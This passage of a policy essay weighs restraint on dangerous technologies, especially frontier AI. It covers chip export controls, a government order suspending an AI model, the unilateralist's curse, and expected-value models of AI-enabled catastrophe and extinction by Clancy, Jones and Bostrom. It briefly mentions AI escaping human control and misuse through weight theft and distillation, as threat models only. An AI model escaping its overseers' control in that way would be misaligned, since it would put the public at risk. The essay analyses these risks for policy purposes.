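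Reynolds thought inspectors would have little to look for in nanotechnology. Training a frontier AI model is far more conspicuous. Only a few companies can afford it, and they need large data centers that use as much electricity as a city. The most advanced chips come from a handful of factories, which depend on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can make. A government that wanted to limit training could start with a short list of sites and suppliers. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022. Smugglers evade the rules, but they have to move physical goods to do it.

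Restraint is harder to maintain after a model has been trained. A thief can copy the model's weights in far less time than it took to produce them. A competitor who can't steal the weights may still send the model a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that Chinese laboratories do this.

Training costs also keep falling. If the cost of training a model with a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $12 million in four years. A limit that covers five companies today might then have to cover hundreds. Control over chips and data centers can therefore delay a capability's arrival, and perhaps determine who gets it first, but it probably can't keep the capability rare for decades.

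Commercial value makes restraint even harder. Funders gave up molecular manufacturing easily because there was nothing to sell. When Fable went offline for 18 days, Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had been using it. Officials also had reason to end the dispute quickly, because a long ban might have damaged confidence in the whole American industry.

### What restraint costs

Restraint can also reduce people's privacy. To obey the June order without cutting everyone off, Anthropic would have had to check every user's nationality. It already keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and it admits that customers dislike this. Watching a few dozen data centers would be much less intrusive than watching every biology laboratory or every user of a powerful model. This is a strong reason to restrain a technology early, while only a few organizations have it. If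 governments wait until anyone can use it to cause a catastrophe, they may have to resort to something like the pervasive policing that Bostrom contemplated in the vulnerable world hypothesis.

Another drawback is secrecy. The Commerce letter was confidential until Bloomberg published it, so for four days the public could rely only on descriptions of it. Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies. Officials sometimes have good reasons not to publish, as when the details would help an attacker, but people can't easily challenge a restriction if they don't know the evidence for it. The demand for access to encrypted messages in 2001 failed partly because its opponents could argue against it in public.

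Restraint also gives power to whoever enforces it. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. This does not prove that officials were punishing a company they disliked, but a law with clear standards would make it easier to find out. In his essay, Amodei proposed limiting the blocking power to four kinds of risk and asked for protection against favoritism. He also warned that AI itself could help a government watch its citizens on a scale that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing laws.

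The hardest loss to measure is the work that restraint prevents. The suspended tuberculosis grants are recorded, but nobody tracks the experiments that scientists decided not to propose. Restraint can even weaken defense. For two weeks in June, the order meant to protect American security kept Mythos 5 from the people using it to repair software.

### The unilateralist's curse

If several well-meaning people can each take a risky step alone, the one who most overestimates its benefits takes it. A ban is one answer to this problem, which Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper.

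Suppose five laboratories could each publish the design of a dangerous virus, and publication would do more harm than good. Each laboratory decides independently and has a 16 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it should publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes is about 58 percent. With 20 laboratories it is about 97 percent, although each is as careful as before.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should defer to the group. If the five laboratories voted and followed the majority, the chance of a wrong decision to publish would fall to about 3 percent. The synthesis of horsepox is a plausible real case of the problem. Many scientists might have been able to synthesize the virus, and most presumably saw no good reason to, but one team's decision to do it was enough.

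The curse also applies to vetoes. If any one of the five could block publication, and each had a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking a useful paper dangerous, at least one would block it 58 percent of the time. The Fable order somewhat resembled such a veto. The Commerce Department acted without the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licenses, so nobody outside Commerce had to agree that the danger was serious.

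A vote helps less if the voters all make the same mistake. Scientists in one field may all overestimate the value of their work, and officials may all be frightened just after an attack. A vote also doesn't stop someone who wants to cause harm and won't abide by the result.

### Who is entitled to decide

The people who best understand a dangerous technology usually have a stake in it. Scientists want to publish, and AI companies want to sell their products. Governments depend less on any one project, but a government may itself cheat, as the Soviet program showed. This is a reason to give the decision to people who don't stand to gain from it, with experts advising them.

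In 1976, Harvard's plans for a recombinant DNA laboratory alarmed many residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the city council halted the riskier experiments. It appointed a review board of local citizens from outside the field, who questioned scientists on both sides for several months. The board recommended letting the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's, and the council agreed in February 1977. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centers of biotechnology, so local restraint evidently didn't drive the work away.

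Cambridge had months to decide, and its residents were the people most exposed to an accident. Neither condition holds when someone has just found a way to misuse a frontier model. For such cases, a legislature could define unacceptable risk in advance, let an agency act quickly on that standard, and require the agency to explain its decision to a court soon afterward. An emergency order that expired after a few weeks unless independent testers confirmed the danger would have met every need the government stated in June.

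No national arrangement gives people in other countries a say. Foreign customers lost access to Fable because of an American decision, and they would also be among the victims if an American model helped someone start a pandemic. The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest the world has come to a joint decision about such a technology. Nearly every country has joined it, but after half a century it has no inspectors.

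## How to weigh large benefits against a small chance of catastrophe

Anyone who decides whether to restrain a dangerous technology has to compare the deaths that restraint would prevent with the deaths it would cause. The simplest way is to compare expected deaths, the number of lives at stake multiplied by the probability of losing them.

### Counting expected lives

Suppose a technology would save b lives a year and restraint would delay it by T years. The delay costs b × T lives. Suppose restraint also lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill L people from p0 to p1. It saves lives on balance if

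(p0 − p1) × L > b × T.

If the technology would save 1 million lives a year, delaying it by two years would lose 2 million lives. To save more lives than that on average, the delay has to lower the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people by more than 2 percentage points, for example from 5 percent to below 3. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, a reduction of more than 0.025 percentage points (1 in 4,000) is enough.

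Restraint may achieve nothing because someone else builds the technology anyway. If that happens in three cases out of four, and patients still wait two years in every case, the first threshold rises from 2 points to 8. But if the other developers also deliver the benefits on time, restraint does no harm in those three cases, and the threshold returns to 2. People who argue that restraint is useless because others will build the technology should therefore also accept that it may do less harm than they fear. If delay raises the risk of catastrophe, as Drexler argued, restraint leads to more deaths through both the delayed benefits and the added risk.

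Counting years of life instead of lives can change the answer too. If the delayed treatment would give each patient 10 more years and the average victim of the catastrophe would lose 40, the 2-point threshold falls to half a point.

Righetti estimates that, in a scenario with lone attackers, AI without further safeguards would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Withholding AI altogether to prevent them would do more harm than good if AI saved more than 12,000 people a year, which is a small number for a technology that could speed up much of medicine. Withholding only the help that someone would need to make a virus is far easier to justify, because it delays far fewer benefits.

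The test is weak because nobody can measure p0 − p1. Forecasters disagree by much more than 0.025 points, so people on either side can choose a plausible number that gives the answer they want.

### Posner and Sunstein on improbable disasters

Richard Posner, a US appeals court judge, defended this kind of calculation in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He thought governments neglected disasters that are very unlikely but enormously harmful. To show that even a tiny probability can matter, he put a deliberately low value of $600 trillion on the human race. A particle accelerator with a 1 in 10 million annual chance of destroying humanity would then have an expected cost of $60 million a year.

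When the probability of a disaster is unknown, Posner suggested dividing what a government spends on preventing it by the damage it would do, to find the probability implied by that spending. A government that spends $100 million a year to prevent a pandemic that would cost $100 trillion is acting as if the yearly chance were one in a million. An official who thinks the real chance is one in a thousand has a reason to look for more preventive measures to fund.

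This is a useful check, but it assumes the spending removes the whole risk. If the spending would remove only 1 percent of the risk, the chance of catastrophe has to be a hundred times higher to justify the same budget. Low spending may also mean that nobody has found anything else worth buying.

Sunstein had criticized the precautionary principle because inaction is risky too, but in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) he defended a version of it for catastrophes. Under its most modest form, officials need only take the expected harm of an unlikely disaster seriously, which people often fail to do. Sunstein would also let a society pay extra to avoid a catastrophe, as people do when they buy insurance. One reason is that a disaster can destroy the institutions that survivors depend on, so 100 million deaths in one event may be more than a hundred times as bad as one million.

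When nobody can assign probabilities, Sunstein thought it could be reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst case, if that didn't mean giving up too much. This is not much help when every option could end in catastrophe, as both allowing and forbidding research on a dangerous virus might. Sunstein recognized this and wanted officials to consider the catastrophic risks of precautions as well. But officials choosing between two catastrophes of similar size need at least a rough idea of which is more likely.

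### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman had a more radical reason to distrust ordinary cost-benefit analysis. People can learn from experience how often small disasters happen, but the largest ones, which may account for most of the expected harm, are so rare that past experience gives little information about them.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of an attack that kills a million people, and that each tenfold larger attack is a hundredth as likely. Attacks that kill 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion people then contribute 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 expected deaths, and an analyst can safely ignore the largest. If each tenfold larger attack is instead a fifth as likely, the contributions are 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. More than half of the expected deaths then come from the attack that kills 1 billion people, which would be larger than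 any in history.

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved a general result he called the dismal theorem. He asked how much a society should pay today for a little extra income in a future that might be disastrous. If today's income is 1 and Y is the growth between now and then, future income is e^Y. An extra dollar is worth more to poorer people, and in a standard model its value is e^(−ηY), where η measures how strongly people dislike risk.

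If Y follows a bell curve whose spread is known, the average value of the extra dollar is finite. But if people have to estimate the spread from n past observations, the average is infinite, however large n is, because the probability of a very bad Y shrinks only as a power of its size while the value of the extra dollar grows exponentially. Taken literally, this result implies that the society should pay any price for protection.

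Weitzman avoided the infinity by assuming that income can't fall below a certain level, but acknowledged that the answer then depends heavily on that level, which nobody knows. William Nordhaus, who developed an influential economic model of climate change, replied in 2011 that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. Deaths from misuse can't exceed the world's population, so expected deaths are always finite. The expected loss can be infinite only if people place an unlimited value on avoiding extinction.

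Weitzman's theorem is a good reason to distrust any estimate that leaves out the worst cases. It doesn't help much in choosing a policy, because restraint also has poorly understood worst cases, and comparing two infinite losses doesn't show which policy is better. Weitzman himself asked whether his "generalized precautionary principle" would freeze all progress if people took it too literally.

He listed biotechnology and nanotechnology among possible nightmares but considered climate change more worrying. He argued that engineered crops are unlikely to overwhelm wild plants because evolution has already tried countless combinations of genes. That is some reassurance about accidents on farms, but very little about an attacker trying to make something harmful.

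### Clancy on a year without science

Matt Clancy, a research fellow at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed attempt to quantify this tradeoff. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), Clancy asks whether the world would be better off if all science stopped for one year.

He assumes that a year of science eventually raises incomes by 0.25 percent and accounts for a little over half of a year's normal gain in life expectancy. These benefits take an average of 74 years to arrive, with 20 for a discovery to become a technology in the leading countries and 54 for the technology to reach the average person. He weighs them against a "time of perils," when many more people will be able to make engineered viruses. In his main model, this period starts in 15 years, and another year of science brings it a year closer.

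In Clancy's simplest calculation, a parent cares about one child and one grandchild. A year of science improves the grandchild's life by about 0.125 percent through income and 0.26 percent through health. But it also exposes the child to one more dangerous year, and if the child dies then, the grandchild is never born. The chance of the child dying that year therefore counts twice, and science is worth it if double that chance is less than the total benefit of 0.385 percent. The break-even chance is about 0.19 percent.

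His fuller models give break-even values of 0.13 to 0.15 percent a year. In today's population, 0.13 percent would mean more than 10 million deaths every year for as long as the danger lasted. The higher figure equals a disaster that kills half of humanity once every 320 years.

To estimate the danger, Clancy used a forecasting tournament in which 170 people, about half superforecasters and half subject experts, debated the risks. He calculated that the superforecasters' answers imply 0.0021 percent extra mortality a year, or about 170,000 deaths, and the experts' answers imply 0.0385 percent, or about 3 million. Both are well below break-even. In his preferred model, the experts' estimate reduces the value of science by about 30 percent.

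Including the risk of extinction can reverse the result. The superforecasters' answers imply a 1 in 625,000 chance of extinction each year during the time of perils, while the experts' imply 1 in 4,375. Clancy therefore asks how valuable the future after the present era would have to be for a pause to be worthwhile. On the experts' figures, it would have to be worth more than roughly 100 to 500 years of the world's current well-being, a value many people would accept. On the superforecasters' figures, the threshold is about 19,000 to 91,000 years. The answer depends mostly on whose forecast of extinction is right and how much the distant future is worth, and hardly at all on when the danger begins.

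Clancy prefers the superforecasters' estimates, partly because he had answers from only 14 biosecurity experts and because the most worried participants also gave higher probabilities to unrelated disasters such as asteroid impacts. That pattern suggests a general pessimism. He puts the chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk at about 6 percent. He acknowledges that even a 6 percent chance could justify deciding against faster science if the loss were large enough.

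The tournament took place in 2022, before ChatGPT. In 2025 its organizer, the Forecasting Research Institute, asked experts how likely people were to cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent a year, or 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The institute found that a model had already done so. This increase alone would reach Clancy's break-even only if the extra epidemics killed an average of almost 900 million people each. The newer forecasts therefore probably don't overturn his result about mortality, but they leave the question of extinction open.

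Clancy's study is less informative about the restraints people actually propose. Hardly anyone wants to stop all science, and the average benefit of science is the wrong thing to compare with the danger of a few experiments on deadly viruses. Clancy himself makes an exception for fields where the risk is unusually obvious, such as gain-of-function research.

He also thinks that if the danger is as high as the experts believe, there is an even chance that scientists have already made the necessary discoveries and that attackers are only waiting for better AI. In that case, stopping biological research would save nobody, and restricting access to AI models and synthetic DNA would be much more useful.

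### Jones on growth and extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for the wealth that AI could bring. His working paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) is mainly about AI that escapes human control, but the same calculation applies to extinction caused by misuse.

In Jones's first model, AI makes incomes grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone each year. Jones says the risk figures are made up for illustration. The average American values a year of life at about six years' consumption, and this value rises as people get richer. People should use the AI until a year of life is worth more than 10 years' consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk.

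If the annual risk of extinction is 1 percent and every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, they should continue for 40 years. They would become 55 times richer and face a one in three chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2 percent, the ratio of growth to risk is only 5, and they should stop immediately. If the risk is 1 percent but extra income loses its value faster, they should stop after four and a half years, by which time they would have accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction.

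In a second model, people take the whole risk at once. The table shows the largest chance of extinction they should accept. When γ is close to 1, each doubling of income adds about the same well-being. A higher γ means extra income loses value faster as people get richer.

| γ | Incomes grow 10% a year | Unlimited income at once | 10% growth, and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
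| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the second row, where γ is 2, an average American's well-being today is 6 on a scale where death is 0, and no amount of money can raise it above 7. Even instant unlimited wealth would therefore justify at most a one in seven chance of death. Ordinary growth would gradually bring people closer to 7 without AI, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7 percent. This ceiling doesn't apply to longer lives, because a second century of life is worth about as much as the first. The acceptable risk therefore depends much more on whether AI will extend lives than on how rich it will make people.

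Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies like the certain death of 10 percent of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. By this measure, most catastrophic misuse looks like a fairly small risk. A 10 percent chance of an attack that kills 100 million people gives each person about a 1 in 800 chance of dying, which is below every figure in the table. But the table compares having AI with never having it, so it doesn't show that people should accept a risk they could avoid by waiting a year or adding a safeguard. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until safety work has reduced the risk.

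Tom Houlden's post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* examines what happens if growth continues without AI and if people can use a pause to make AI safer. Normal growth weakens the case for taking large risks because it makes forgoing AI more attractive. An update in August 2025 reported that a coding error had caused the post to miss some cases in which a pause is best. The conclusions of such models can therefore be fragile even when nobody disputes the assumptions.

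### The people who die during a delay

Bostrom, who proposed the vulnerable world hypothesis, has since argued forcefully against long delays in building superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he points out that 170,000 people die every day, and he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. Building it immediately would increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent. When Bostrom also assumes that safety research gradually lowers the risk, the best delay is usually a few years or less.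 He favors reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully.

The 97 percent figure comes almost entirely from the assumption of 1,400 years, and it isn't a recommendation to accept that risk. Bostrom observes that few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double the time they have left. His later models allow for this reluctance but still count only people who are alive now. In a note with the paper, he warns that a final judgment would have to include other important factors. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the argument for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

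Bostrom's number of deaths sets an upper limit on b. If a technology could end all death, a two-year delay would result in about 124 million deaths. To make up for this, restraint would have to lower the chance of extinction by almost 1.6 percentage points. Preventing an attack that kills 100 million people would not be enough, even if the attack were otherwise certain. But it is a mistake to credit AI with every medical advance it might eventually make, and then count all the lives those advances would save against a short pause or a safeguard that barely slows medicine.

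Patients and the hypothetical victims of a future attack differ less than it seems, although some people also feel that the patients should count for more because they already exist and are ill. While doctors can name people who have tuberculosis, nobody can name those whom a suspended research project would have saved. The patients' deaths are more certain than the attack, but expected value already accounts for this.

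### Consent and fairness

Adding up lives also leaves out whether people agreed to the risk. Unlike a patient who can refuse surgery, people exposed to the risk of engineered viruses cannot opt out, and the developers who create that risk have not asked most of them.

Requiring everyone's consent would be unworkable, though, because a single person could veto any technology, or a single patient any restraint on it. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a more practical standard, under which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. People accept some danger from other drivers, for example, because they benefit from roads too. For a dangerous technology, this standard would require that the people at risk get a reasonable share of the benefits and some say in the rules.

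Clancy's figures suggest that this doesn't happen automatically. He estimates that a new technology takes 54 years to get from the leading countries to the average person, whereas an engineered pandemic could spread around the world in weeks or months. A poor country might therefore share the danger at once but wait decades for most of the benefits.

Poor people may still have the strongest reason to want the technology. Jones finds that they should accept larger risks than rich people, because extra income is worth more to them. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should prefer earlier dates for superintelligence. But they gain only if the benefits reach them in time. A plan to deliver cheap medicines and vaccines quickly would therefore save more lives and make it fairer to expose them to the risk.

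Another response to these objections is to set a fixed limit on risk, which no benefit can override. Raman and colleagues want companies and governments to settle for "good, not perfect" thresholds and to err on the side of safety. Under a fixed limit, a developer can't excuse a bad test result by raising its estimate of the benefits. But the limit can also rule out a technology that would save far more lives than it endangers, so it makes more sense for risks of mass death than for the economic losses and misinformation that these researchers also cover.

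### Future generations

Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that the difference between a war that killed everyone and one that killed 99 percent of people was greater than the difference between the 99 percent war and peace. After the 99 percent war, the survivors could rebuild, and humanity might survive for a very long time.

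Counting future people makes a large difference to the test. If extinction would prevent another 100 billion lives, a two-year delay that leads to 2 million deaths is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 54,000. With trillions of future lives, a reduction far too small for anyone to detect would justify the delay. But restraint becomes just as hard to defend if it raises the chance of extinction by a similarly tiny amount, perhaps by delaying a vaccine, so the whole decision would depend on a difference that nobody can estimate.

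Giving the future more weight doesn't always lower the acceptable risk in Jones's models either. If AI brings wealth but not longer lives, the acceptable risk falls toward zero as people give the future more weight. If AI lengthens lives, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 percent, because future people would also live longer. This strange result is a reason not to rely on the model for decisions about the far future.

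Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies governments spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They think democratic governments can't base their policies on the argument from future generations, because it would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today. Most catastrophic misuse would leave survivors, so concern for future generations is a reason to give special attention to the few threats that might leave none.

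### Risks that would have been cheap to reduce

A project can do far more good than harm and still be reckless. Suppose a technology would save a million lives a year for ten years but has a 1 percent chance of enabling an attack that kills 100 million people. It would save 10 million lives and cause 1 million expected deaths. Now suppose a safeguard would halve the risk but delay the project by a month. The delay would lead to about 83,000 deaths, while the safeguard would prevent 500,000 expected deaths. A developer who skipped the safeguard would be responsible for more than 400,000 additional expected deaths. The 10 million lives saved would not excuse this, because the developer could have saved nearly all of them with the safeguard in place.

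The expected-value test should therefore apply to each precaution separately, as well as to the technology as a whole. Amodei's objection to treating AI as a throw of the dice is sound on this point. Benefits can justify only the risk that remains after developers have taken the worthwhile precautions.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks how far such precautions should go. This time he includes misuse, and his August 2025 slides list both "bad actors" and loss of control. US agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's average income. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up almost 4 percent of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

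In Jones's main example, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction within ten years, and spending could remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's national output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of output every year, which reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The calculation counts only people alive today.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1 percent of output a year, and it was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the simulations. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. The case for spending therefore depends heavily on whether money can effectively reduce the risk. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari of the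 Federal Reserve Bank of New York pointed to the "huge uncertainty" about the inputs, but thought that economists should not abandon important problems because they lack data.

Effective precautions against misuse seem to exist. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey thought that safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders would together cut the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic from 1.5 percent to 0.4 percent, removing about nine-tenths of the increase they attributed to AI. These figures are opinions, but screening costs so little that it would be worthwhile even if the experts greatly overestimated its effect.

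Safeguards on AI models are harder to judge, because a filter that costs the developer little may still delay vaccine research and harm future patients.
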